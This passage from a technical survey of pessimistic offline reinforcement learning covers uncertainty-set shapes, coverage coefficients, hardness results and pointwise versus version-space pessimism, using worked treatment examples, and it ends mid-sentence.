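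Much of the theory concerns the shape of the uncertainty set. A set is *s-rectangular* if the opponent can choose the transitions out of each state independently of those out of other states. For compact, convex s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that strong duality holds and that some best policy depends only on the current state, although it may need to randomise. The policy's overall value lacks the shape that Sion's theorem requires, so the proof applies the theorem to the choice in one state at a time, where the payoff is linear in the action probabilities and in the transition probabilities. If the opponent can also choose independently for each action, the set does not need to be convex.

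Convexity matters in one of Grand-Clément's examples, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which, perhaps because someone swapped the labels in the log. After each visit, the agent returns to the starting state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing by coin toss every time guarantees a value of 2.37. If the agent tosses a coin only for the first choice, sees which state it reaches, and then always takes the good action, it guarantees 4.29.

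To make the set convex, we would add models in which each action leads to the good state with some probability between 0 and 1. In the model where this probability is 1/2 for both actions, the agent learns nothing from observing the result, and no policy earns more than 2.37. The larger set has a saddle point, but using it would almost halve the guarantee of a learner whose data had ruled out the added models. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, for any compact set, strong duality implies that some best policy depends only on the current state.

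Version spaces of models are usually not rectangular, because a likelihood test limits the total misfit across all states. Suppose a patient recovers only if two treatments in a row succeed, and each treatment succeeded for 60 of 100 patients in the log. The version space contains every model whose total log-likelihood is at most 6 below the best. In the worst of these models, each treatment succeeds with probability 0.48, so the patient recovers with probability 0.23. Either probability can be as low as 0.43 if the other is 0.60. A rectangular set that contains the version space must also include the model where both are 0.43, which lowers the bound to 0.18.

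Links between states can also let a policy hedge. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, recast here with patients, half of the patients have illness X and half have illness Y, and the same unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects both. The only treatment for X is worth $1-p$. Patients with Y can receive a drug worth $2p-1$ or no treatment, worth 0. For a patient known to have Y, the cautious choice is to withhold the drug. For the whole group, withholding it guarantees 0, since $p$ might be 1. Giving the drug to half of the patients with Y yields

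$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1) = 0.25$$

whatever $p$ is. The best pessimistic policy for one illness therefore depends on how common the other is. If $p$ could differ between the illnesses, as in a rectangular set, no policy could guarantee more than 0.

These tighter bounds can be very hard to compute. Grand-Clément proves that for general sets of models, even convex ones, deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case value falls below a given number is NP-hard. In the proof, a traveller earns a reward on every visit home, and the opponent chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of leaving each city must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of entering it. The opponent can push the reward down to a certain minimum only if some route visits every city exactly once before returning home, and deciding whether such a route exists is a classic NP-hard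 problem.

Some non-rectangular sets are easier to handle. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proves strong duality for sets in which a few shared factors determine the transitions in all states and the opponent chooses each factor independently. For these sets, some optimal policy is deterministic. A likelihood test does not generally produce a set of this form, so a learner that uses such a test may have to accept an approximate minimum or a looser bound.

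## How missing coverage enters the guarantee

The gap between a comparator's true value and its lower bound limits the learner's loss. This gap depends on how well the log covers the comparator, although the learner never measures coverage. The test limits a hypothesis's average error over the log, so a surviving hypothesis can be badly wrong only where the log contains little data.

### Little data, large errors

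Suppose doctors make a single choice between four treatments, and the class contains every function that gives each treatment a value from 0 to 10. With only one step, a function's Bellman error for a treatment is the value it gives minus the treatment's mean reward. The threshold is 0.16 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, assume a function's score equals its average squared error. If a treatment makes up a share $p$ of the log, an error of $e$ on that treatment adds $pe^2$ to the score, so a surviving function can underrate the treatment by at most $\sqrt{0.16/p}$.

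| Treatment | Share of the log | True mean | Largest error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 32% | 5.0 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| C | 4% | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| D | 0% | 8.0 | No limit | 0 |

The learner picks A and loses 1.0 relative to C, which is within C's gap of 2.0. The shares affect the bounds only because the score is an average over the log, so a rare treatment has little weight. D's bound is the lowest value in the class.

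Other pessimistic methods have to estimate coverage. Xie and colleagues compare theirs with a 2020 method that ignores future rewards after any state-action pair that is rare in the log. That method requires estimating how often each pair occurs, which is difficult in a large state space and introduces its own errors.

### From errors on the data to errors in value

In a problem with many steps, a wrong value in one state affects the values of earlier states. To see how much, take any bounded function $f$ and follow one trajectory of the policy $\pi$. Then

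$$f(s_0,a_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[f(s_t,a_t) - \gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr],$$

because every term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The left side averages to $J_f(\pi)$, the value that $f$ gives the policy. Subtracting $J(\pi)$, the average of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, leaves

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(f(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr)\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\bigl[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\bigr].$$

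This proves the formula for the error in a policy's value used in the validity argument. Jiang and Xie call it Bellman error telescoping. We can check it on the earlier treatment example, where a false function gave 6.3 instead of 4.5 at the time of treatment. Its only Bellman error was 4 in the ill state, which a patient reaches one step later with probability ½. The formula gives $0.9 \times \tfrac12 \times 4 = 1.8$, which equals the difference between 6.3 and 4.5.

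The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own visits, while the test controls errors over the log. The concentrability coefficient connects the two. By definition, $d^\pi(s,a) \leq C_\pi\, d^D(s,a)$ for every state and action, so any function $g$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g^2] \leq C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[g^2].$$

Now let $f$ be the surviving function that gives $\pi$ its lowest value. An average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square, so

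$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi) - J^-(\pi) &= \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\bigl[\mathcal{T}^\pi f - f\bigr] \\
&\leq \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\bigl[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\bigr]} \\
&\leq \frac{\sqrt{C_\pi}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\bigl[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\bigr]}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Under Bellman completeness, Jiang and Xie bound the last expectation by $2\varepsilon$, twice the threshold. The threshold shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the gap is at most of order

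$$\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}\cdot\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

As in the bandit, halving this bound takes four times the data, or a coefficient a quarter as large.

### The size of the constants

The earlier numerical case had a million logged steps, values from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 0.23. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the best possible coverage, $C_\pi = 1$, the gap is at most

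$$\frac{\sqrt{2 \times 0.23}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 6.8.$$

A policy worth 7 could therefore have a lower bound of 0.2. The factor of 2 is a simplification. With explicit constants, Xie and colleagues bound the root-mean-square Bellman error by 1.1 in this case, which makes the gap 11, more than the whole scale.

Reducing the gap from 6.8 to 1 would take about 46 million steps, or 230 million if $C_\pi$ were 5. With a longer horizon, such as $\gamma = 0.99$, both $V_{\max}$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ are ten times as large, so the gap is a hundred times as large, or ten times as large relative to $V_{\max}$.

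A much simpler calculation shows how loose these numbers are. If $C_\pi = 1$, the log has the same distribution as the policy's own visits, so ten times the average logged reward estimates the policy's value. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million rewards between 0 and 1 determine that value to within 0.014 with 95% probability. The general bound, which has to hold for every candidate policy and every complete function class, is about 500 times wider. The formula is useful for seeing how the gap changes with the amount of data and the coverage, but it predicts the gap in any one application poorly.

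### Finer measures of coverage

The coefficient $C_\pi$ depends on the single worst state-action pair, but the derivation uses it only to compare the Bellman errors of functions in the class. Two smaller coefficients can take its place:

$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]}, \qquad C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f]\bigr)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]}.$$

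Xie and colleagues use the first. The second is never larger, because it lets positive and negative errors cancel over the policy's visits.

The second coefficient can give a tighter bound than $C_\pi$ even if the class contains every possible function. It is then at most the average of $(d^\pi/d^D)^2$ over the log, whereas $C_\pi$ is the maximum of $d^\pi/d^D$. Suppose a policy chooses a common treatment 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and these treatments make up 99% and 1% of the log. The maximum ratio is 10, but the average squared ratio is only 1.8, which makes the bound on the gap 2.3 times smaller.

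The improvement can be much greater for functions that are linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$. Under completeness, the Bellman errors are linear in the features too. Write $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the policy's average feature vector and $\Sigma_D$ for the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data distribution. Then

$$C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi \leq \bar\phi_\pi^\top\, \Sigma_D^{-1}\, \bar\phi_\pi,$$

so the log only has to cover one direction, the policy's average feature vector.

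For example, suppose every patient in a log received half a dose of drug A and half a dose of drug B, with an average benefit of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the class, the benefit of a mixture is always the weighted average of the two drugs' benefits. Drug A alone could then have a benefit of 10 and drug B a benefit of 2, or the reverse. A new policy gives a full dose of A to half of the patients and a full dose of B to the others. It never takes a logged action, so $C_\pi$ is infinite. $C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi$ is also infinite, because a function that is 1 too high for A and 1 too low for B has no error on the log.

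Under the new policy, however, those two errors cancel. The policy's average features are half A and half B, the same as in the log, so $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi = 1$. With unlimited data, its lower bound is 6, which is its true value. The policy of giving everyone drug A has a lower bound of 2.

This result depends on the assumption about mixtures. If the class allowed the drugs to interact, the log would contain no information about full doses, and $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi$ would be infinite too. In general, enlarging the class can raise the two finer coefficients but never lower them. Jiang and Xie also note that a small $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi$ guarantees an accurate estimate only of the overall value. To know the values of individual states, the learner needs a small $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$.

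In the linear case, the loss shrinks to zero as the log grows if the logged features span every direction, so that $\Sigma_D$ has full rank. Xie and colleagues point out that a learner can check this condition on the log but cannot verify a bound on $C_\pi$.

### Visits outside the data

A policy may spend nearly all its time in well-covered states and occasionally visit states the log does not cover. Even the finer coefficients can then be infinite, although most of the policy's value can be estimated well. The main theorem of Xie and colleagues handles this by splitting the policy's visits into two parts.

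Choose any constant $C \geq 1$ and any distribution $\nu$ over states and actions that the log covers with a coefficient of at most $C$, in the sense of $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$. Leaving out constants and misspecification, the loss relative to $\pi$ is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{on-support error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\max\bigl(d^\pi(s,a) - \nu(s,a),\,0\bigr)\bigl[\Delta(s,a) - \gamma(\mathcal{P}^\pi\Delta)(s,a)\bigr]}_{\text{off-support error}}.$$

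Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two surviving functions that give $\pi$ its highest and lowest values, and $\mathcal{P}^\pi\Delta$ is the expected difference at the next step. The first term covers the visits that $\nu$ accounts for, and the second covers the rest.

In a variant of the earlier example, the policy still chooses a rare treatment 10% of the time, but this treatment makes up only 0.1% of the log. There is one step, and values range from 0 to 10. With $C = 100$, $\nu$ can equal the policy's own distribution, so there is no off-support error, but the on-support error is ten times as large as at $C = 1$. With $C = 1$ and $\nu$ equal to the data distribution, 9.9% of the policy's visits are left over, and they add at most $0.099 \times 10 = 0.99$ in off-support error.

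| On-support error at $C = 1$ | Total with $C = 100$ | Total with $C = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (shorter log) | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 (longer log) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

It is better to count the rare treatment as covered with the longer log, but not with the shorter one. The guarantee holds for every choice of $C$ and $\nu$, so the best split applies automatically. Some other methods cap the density ratio at a level the user must set in advance, which is difficult without a way to test different settings.

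The off-support error also vanishes if the surviving functions agree outside the data. Suppose the rare treatment is a generic version of the common drug, and every function in the class gives both drugs the same value. The log then determines the value of both, no matter how rarely the generic appears. If their true values differ, realizability fails and the bound may be invalid.

Poor coverage also magnifies the effect of misspecification. The full theorem adds a term of order $\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}} + \varepsilon_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{F}})}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{F}}$ measures how far the class is from being complete. If the two errors sum to 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the term is about 1 for $C = 1$ and 5 for $C = 25$.

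The behaviour policy is always well covered. If it alone produced the log, its coefficient is 1, so a learner that includes it among the candidates can do worse than it by at most an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the numbers used above, however, this bound is still 6.8 out of 10.

### Why good coverage and a correct class are not enough

The bound on the gap requires Bellman completeness for the comparator. Completeness is a demanding assumption, but Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that good coverage and a class containing the optimal value function are not enough to replace it. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using an example in which the learner chooses between only two value functions.

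From the starting state, a safe action leads to a known reward. A risky action leads to one of very many intermediate states, and from there to a final state that is either good or worthless. The risky action can reach only some of the intermediate states, and the learner does not know which. The log also contains the unreachable ones, which lead either to the worthless state or to a mystery state for which the log has no rewards.

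| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the good state from a reachable one | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the mystery state from an unreachable one | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged transitions to the good state | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of logged transitions to the mystery state | 3/8 | 3/8 |

If the good state is worth 1, the safe action is worth 3/8 in both cases, while the risky action is worth 1/4 in case 1 and 1/2 in case 2. The learner must know which case it is in to choose the better action, but the overall frequencies in the log are the same in both. The mystery state is worth 1/3 in case 1 and 1 in case 2. These values make every intermediate state worth the same, whether or not it is reachable, so a class with one function for each case contains the true value function of every policy.

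The Bellman test cannot distinguish the two functions. In case 2, the function for case 1 gives every intermediate state a value of 1/4. A one-step lookahead with it gives 1/2 for reachable states and 1/6 for unreachable ones, and the average over the log is again 1/4. To detect the error, the regression would need a function with different values for the two groups. A complete class would have to include such a function for every possible set of reachable states, so the logarithm of the class's size would grow in proportion to the number of states.

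A learner can still make progress if the same intermediate state appears in the log several times, but such repeats require a lot of data when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states, every algorithm loses at least a constant fraction of the maximum value in some environment of this kind. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, so poor coverage does not explain the loss.

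The difficulty here is that the log includes unreachable states, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If it included only reachable states, the share of transitions to the good state would reveal the answer. Foster and colleagues also prove a version in which policies generate all the data, so the log contains no unreachable states. In that version, the number of samples must grow either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon. The difficulty disappears when transitions are deterministic, because the Bellman targets then have no noise.

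One way around the result is to add a class of density ratios. But Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a class containing the value function and density ratio of one particular policy is not enough to learn a better policy, whatever the coverage. They argue that most algorithms consider many policies and therefore need accurate functions for all of them. If a policy class is exponentially large, a class with a suitable function for each policy may be doubly exponential, and then even its logarithm is exponential.

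### Approximating only the optimal value function

Chen and Jiang avoid assumptions about every policy by approximating only $Q^\star$, the value function of the optimal policy, and that policy's density ratio. Among the functions that pass their weighted test, they choose the one with the lowest value at the start and return the policy that takes the actions with the highest values under that function. The lowest starting value accurately estimates the optimal policy's performance, but the returned policy can be bad.

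Suppose going left eventually earns 1, going right earns 0, and the log covers only the left branch. $Q^\star$ is consistent with the log, but so is a function that wrongly gives the right branch a value of 1 as well. Both have a value of 1 at the start, so taking the minimum does not exclude the false one. A learner that uses the false function may break the tie by going right, and more data on the left branch will not prevent this.

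Chen and Jiang rule out such ties with a gap assumption: in every state, $Q^\star$ rates the best action above the second best by at least a known amount $g$. They first discard every function with a smaller gap. Let $\hat f$ be the lowest survivor and $v^\star$ the optimal policy's value. In a problem with $H$ steps, small average Bellman errors on the optimal policy's visits imply that

$$v^\star \;\geq\; \hat f(\text{start}) \;\geq\; v^\star - H\eta + g \times (\text{expected number of disagreements}),$$

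where $\eta$ is the largest average error that the test allows. A disagreement is a step on the optimal policy's path where $\hat f$ prefers a different action. At each one, $\hat f$ must rate its preferred action at least $g$ above the optimal one, which pushes up its starting value. Since that value cannot exceed $v^\star$, there are at most $H\eta/g$ disagreements on average.

In Chen and Jiang's bounds, learning a good policy takes $H^2/g^2$ times as many samples as estimating $v^\star$ to the same accuracy, where $g$ is the gap. For $H = 10$ and $g = 0.1$, that is 10,000 times as many. If the gap is unknown, they try smaller and smaller guesses and collect online data by running each resulting policy until one earns close to the estimated $v^\star$. A gap alone does not help in Foster and colleagues' example, where the best action already has a clear lead.

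Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that combining $Q^\star$ with Bellman completeness instead of density ratios is not enough either when the log covers the optimal policy but not all the others.

In their construction, the agent first chooses between two actions, $u$ and $v$. One action earns 1 with probability ½ and leads to a random state in group A. The other earns 1 with the slightly higher probability $½ + \Delta$ and leads to a random state in group B. The learner does not know which is which. From group B, the agent can earn 1 with an action that the log covers. From group A, that action earns 0, and the log omits two other actions, one of which earns 1 and the other −2. An agent that knew the environment could therefore earn 1 from either group, so $Q^\star$ gives all these states the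 same value.

The learner cannot safely try the unlogged actions and needs to reach group B. It can either look for the difference of $\Delta$ between the first rewards, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or find an intermediate state that appears in the log both after a first action and before a final one, which takes about $\sqrt{S}$ samples. With less data than either requires, it can only guess and loses about ½ on average, even though the class contains only four functions and the optimal policy's coefficient is at most 2.

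The result does not contradict the guarantee of Xie and colleagues, which requires the class to contain $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy. For the policy that always ends with the logged action, $Q^\pi$ is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so a class containing that function would already encode the groups.

### Estimating values and making decisions

The data in this example narrow $Q^\star$ down to a few functions, but the learner still cannot tell which policy is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore treat estimation and decision-making as separate problems. They also criticise picking the function with the lowest optimal value and then following it, because in the pessimistic game the learner chooses a policy before the worst-case function is selected.

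Suppose two functions are consistent with the data for a choice between actions $x$ and $y$. The first gives them values of 1 and 0, and the second gives 0.49 and 0.51. A learner that first picks the function with the lower maximum will use the second function and choose $y$, which loses 1 if the first function is true. A learner that compares the lowest value of each action will choose $x$, which loses at most 0.02.

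With many steps, functions that describe only optimal values do not determine what an arbitrary policy would earn. Liu and colleagues instead consider the set $\mathcal{M}$ of all models whose optimal value function survives. They define the offline robust decision-estimation coefficient as

$$\min_{\rho}\;\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \rho}\bigl[J_M(\pi_M) - J_M(\pi)\bigr] - \lambda \max_{f} D^{\pi_M}(f \,\|\, M)\right\}.$$

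The learner chooses a distribution $\rho$ over policies. The first term is the expected loss of $\rho$ in model $M$ relative to $\pi_M$, the best policy for that model. In the penalty, $f$ ranges over the surviving functions, and $D^{\pi_M}(f\,\|\,M)$ is the square of $f$'s average Bellman error in $M$ over the state-action pairs that $\pi_M$ visits. The constant $\lambda > 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. A model counts for less if the surviving functions have large average Bellman errors in it under its best policy.

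The guarantee follows from substituting the true model $M^\star$, with optimal policy $\pi^\star$, into the maximum. The learner's expected loss is at most the coefficient plus an estimation error, $\lambda \max_f D^{\pi^\star}(f\,\|\,M^\star)$. The coefficient measures how hard it is to choose a policy that does well under all the remaining models. With completeness or a suitable class of density ratios, the estimation error is of order $\lambda C_{\pi^\star}/n$, apart from factors for the horizon and the size of the classes.

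If $Q^\star$ has a gap of $g$, the coefficient is at most $H^2/(2\lambda g^2)$ plus the estimation error. Setting $\lambda$ in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ makes both terms shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the learner doesn't need to know the gap or collect online data. Liu and colleagues also bound the coefficient for some problems with continuous actions, where the best action is not clearly better than nearby ones, and for objectives that penalise departures from a reference policy. The lower bound makes some such condition unavoidable when the class describes only optimal values.

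### Counting only what the log can support

*Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* (Miyaguchi, 2024) drops the coverage assumption by changing the goal to a policy's worst-case value over all environments that would produce the same data distribution as the true one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this worst-case value equals the policy's value in a truncated environment, where taking any action outside the data's support ends all further reward.

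Suppose a policy earns 1 at every step, but from the sixth step on it takes actions that never occur in the data. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its true value is 10 and its worst-case value is $1 + 0.9 + \cdots + 0.9^4 \approx 4.1$. If a policy stays within the data, its worst-case value equals its true value. So if some optimal policy stays within the data, any policy with a nearly optimal worst-case value also has a nearly optimal true value.

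Miyaguchi proves that the number of samples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case value grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. The proof needs no gap assumption or condition on the data's support, but it requires the function classes to contain the value and weight functions of a policy that is optimal in the truncated environment. Because of this requirement, the lower bound of Liu and colleagues does not apply. In the truncated version of their example, the unlogged actions become worthless, so groups A and B have different values and the class must distinguish them.

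The worst-case value also rules out inference from logged actions to unlogged ones. In the two-drug example, the policy that gives full doses has a worst-case value of zero because the log contains only half doses of each drug. The class of weighted averages gives the same policy a lower bound of 6, but that bound is valid only if mixtures work as the class assumes.

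## Four definitions of the worst case

A learner that uses a version space has to choose which quantity to bound. The lower bound $J^-(\pi)$ applies to a policy's total value. A learner can instead compute a lower bound at every state and action, find the smallest gain over a policy already in use, or limit the shortfall from the best possible policy. These criteria can select different policies even with the same log and the same version space.

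### Pointwise pessimism

Pointwise pessimism lowers the estimate separately at each state and action. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a method of this kind called pessimistic value iteration. It works backwards through a problem with $H$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. At step $h$, a regression on the log predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The method subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$ from this prediction $\hat g_h$ and takes the best action:

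$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat g_h(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a).$$

It also clips $\hat Q_h$ to its possible range, from 0 to $H-h+1$. The regression for step $h-1$ then uses $\hat V_h$ in its target. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ at every step.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the penalty must be at least as large as the regression's error at all states, actions and steps at once. To see what this guarantees, let $g^\star_h$ be the prediction of a perfect regression, and let $\iota_h = g^\star_h - \hat Q_h$ be the amount by which the method underrates a state and action at step $h$. Jin and colleagues split the loss relative to the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ into three sums:

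$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) ={}& \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[\iota_h] - \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] \\
&+ \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\bigl[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^\star) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\bigr].
\end{aligned}
$$

If the penalty is large enough, $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$, because the regression can be too low by $\Gamma_h$ before the method subtracts $\Gamma_h$ again. The sum over the learned policy's visits can then only reduce the loss. The sum on the second line is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ takes the actions that $\hat Q_h$ rates highest. This leaves

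$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \leq 2\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr].$$

As with a version space, the loss depends only on the uncertainty about the comparator. Without the penalty, the sum of errors over the learned policy's visits could also be large, because the policy and the errors come from the same data. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, and it is the optimizer's curse in a multi-step problem.

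When the rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$, they use the penalty

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum \phi\phi^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the state-action pairs logged at step $h$. For $K$ trajectories, $\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\delta)}$ with a constant $c$. If every state-action pair has its own feature, a pair that appears $n$ times gets a penalty of $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, which shrinks like the intervals for the three arms of the bandit.

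### Adding up separate minima

A policy's value is a sum over steps, and the lowest possible sum can be higher than the sum of each step's lowest possible value. In the example with policies A, B and C, suppose each surviving model splits policy B's value between two steps as follows.

| Model | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| M2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
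| M3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Lowest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The lowest total is 4.5, but the separate minima add up to only 2.0 because they combine the first step of M2 with the second step of M1, and no surviving model contains both. A learner that relied on the separate minima would choose a policy known to be worth 3.0 over B, even though B is worth at least 1.5 more in every surviving model.

Pessimistic value iteration gets its penalties from regression errors instead of a list of models, but it also allows for the worst error at every step at once. Suppose a policy has ten steps, and the estimate of each step's mean reward has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.1. For all ten intervals to contain the true means with 95% probability, each must extend about 0.28 to either side, so the pointwise bound is 2.8 below the estimated total. A version space can instead limit the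 sum of the squared errors, which gives a bound only 1.35 below the estimate at the same 95% probability.

The difference can be even greater when errors cancel between the states that a policy visits. In the earlier two-drug example, the policy that gives half of the patients a full dose of A and the other half a full dose of B has a lower bound of 6. Its pointwise bound is 2, because either drug alone could be worth as little as 2.

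The penalty of Jin and colleagues behaves the same way. For a full dose of drug A, it approaches $0.7\beta$ from above as the number of patients $n$ grows. If we put the policy's average features into the formula instead, we get about $\beta/\sqrt{n}$. Jiang and Xie explain that pessimistic value iteration needs a log that covers every feature direction the comparator visits, whereas the version-space guarantee can hold when the log covers only the average.

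Subtracting a penalty also demands more of the function class. After the subtraction, $\hat Q_h$ may no longer belong to the class, so Bellman completeness does not ensure that the next regression can fit its target. The usual remedy is to assume that the Bellman operator maps every function, even one outside the class, into the class. Jiang and Xie show that, for linear classes, this assumption is equivalent to assuming a linear Markov decision process. The method of Xie and colleagues requires only Bellman completeness.

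Xie and colleagues also claim a statistical advantage for linear classes. Their bound on the loss has the same kind of coverage term as Jin and colleagues' bound, but with $d$ features and $n$ samples it scales as $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{d^2/n}$, apart from logarithms. Their method therefore needs about $d$ times fewer samples to guarantee the same accuracy.

They limit this claim to problems with a small, finite number of actions. An earlier version of their proof covered policies that always take the highest-rated action. It contained a mistake, and correcting it would have made the bound depend on the number of actions. They switched to softmax policies, which favour highly rated actions without always taking the top-rated one.

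The factor of $d$ comes from comparing two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that pointwise methods need that much more data. Jin and colleagues mention that splitting the sample can reduce the factor $d$ in $\beta$. They also prove that, for linear Markov decision processes, no method can improve on their bound by more than factors of the dimension and the horizon.

### Why researchers still use pointwise bounds

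Pointwise methods are much easier to compute. Pessimistic value iteration runs one regression per step, whereas the exact method of Xie and colleagues searches through a whole policy class and for a worst-case function.

It is also easy to replace the linear regression with a neural network, but hard to compute a valid penalty for the network. Jiang and Xie describe a common heuristic that uses the network's last layer as the features $\phi$ in the linear formula, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

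Another practical advantage of Jin and colleagues' analysis is that the steps in the log need not be independent. Whoever collected the data may have changed the policy in response to earlier results, as long as each reward and next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

A learner can also build a version space and then take pointwise minima over it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage*, do this for two-player games such as auctions, where each player has private information about what an item is worth. They keep every reward function $f$ whose average squared error on the log is close to the best, and define a new reward function by the lowest surviving value for each situation $s$ and pair of actions $a$:

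$$\underline{r}(s,a) = \min_{f} f(s,a).$$

The program can then solve one game with fixed rewards, without searching for a new worst-case function whenever a player's strategy changes. The loss against the worst opponent has one term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the amount of data $n$ and another that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ with the number of optimisation rounds $T$.

This convenience requires a stronger coverage condition, because the surviving functions can have their largest errors in different places. Suppose 100 actions are equally common in the log, and 100 surviving functions each underrate a different action by 1. If a policy chooses the actions equally often, each function underrates it by only 0.01, but the lower envelope $\underline{r}$ underrates every action by 1 and therefore underrates the policy by 1. The coverage coefficient in the guarantee is at least 100 here, even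 though the policy and the log have the same distribution.

### The lowest value of a whole policy

Choosing the policy with the highest $J^-(\pi)$ is called absolute pessimism because it concerns a policy's own value rather than its value relative to another policy's. In the example with three surviving models, the choice is A, which has a guaranteed value of 4.8.

The models that give low values to most policies strongly influence this choice. B beats A under M1 and M3, but the learner picks A because A is better by 0.3 under M2, where both have their lowest values. If every policy were worth 5.0 more under M2, perhaps because patients in that model recover more often whatever the treatment, the lower bounds would become 5.0 for A and 6.0 for B. The learner would then switch to B, even though the difference between any two policies would be the same as before in every model.

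Absolute pessimism can also replace a good existing policy with a worse one. Add a policy R, already in use, to the example.

| Model | A | B | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| M2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| M3 (the truth) | 5.2 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |

R has a lower bound of 3.0, so the learner still picks A. It earns 5.2, which is 1.3 less than it would have earned by keeping R. The guarantee relative to the behaviour policy does not rule this out, because the policy in use may not be the one that collected the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a robot whose log comes from activities other than its current task, so matching the behaviour policy would be of little use.

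### The lowest gain over a reference policy

Relative pessimism compares each candidate with a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ inside the same model. Bhardwaj and colleagues choose

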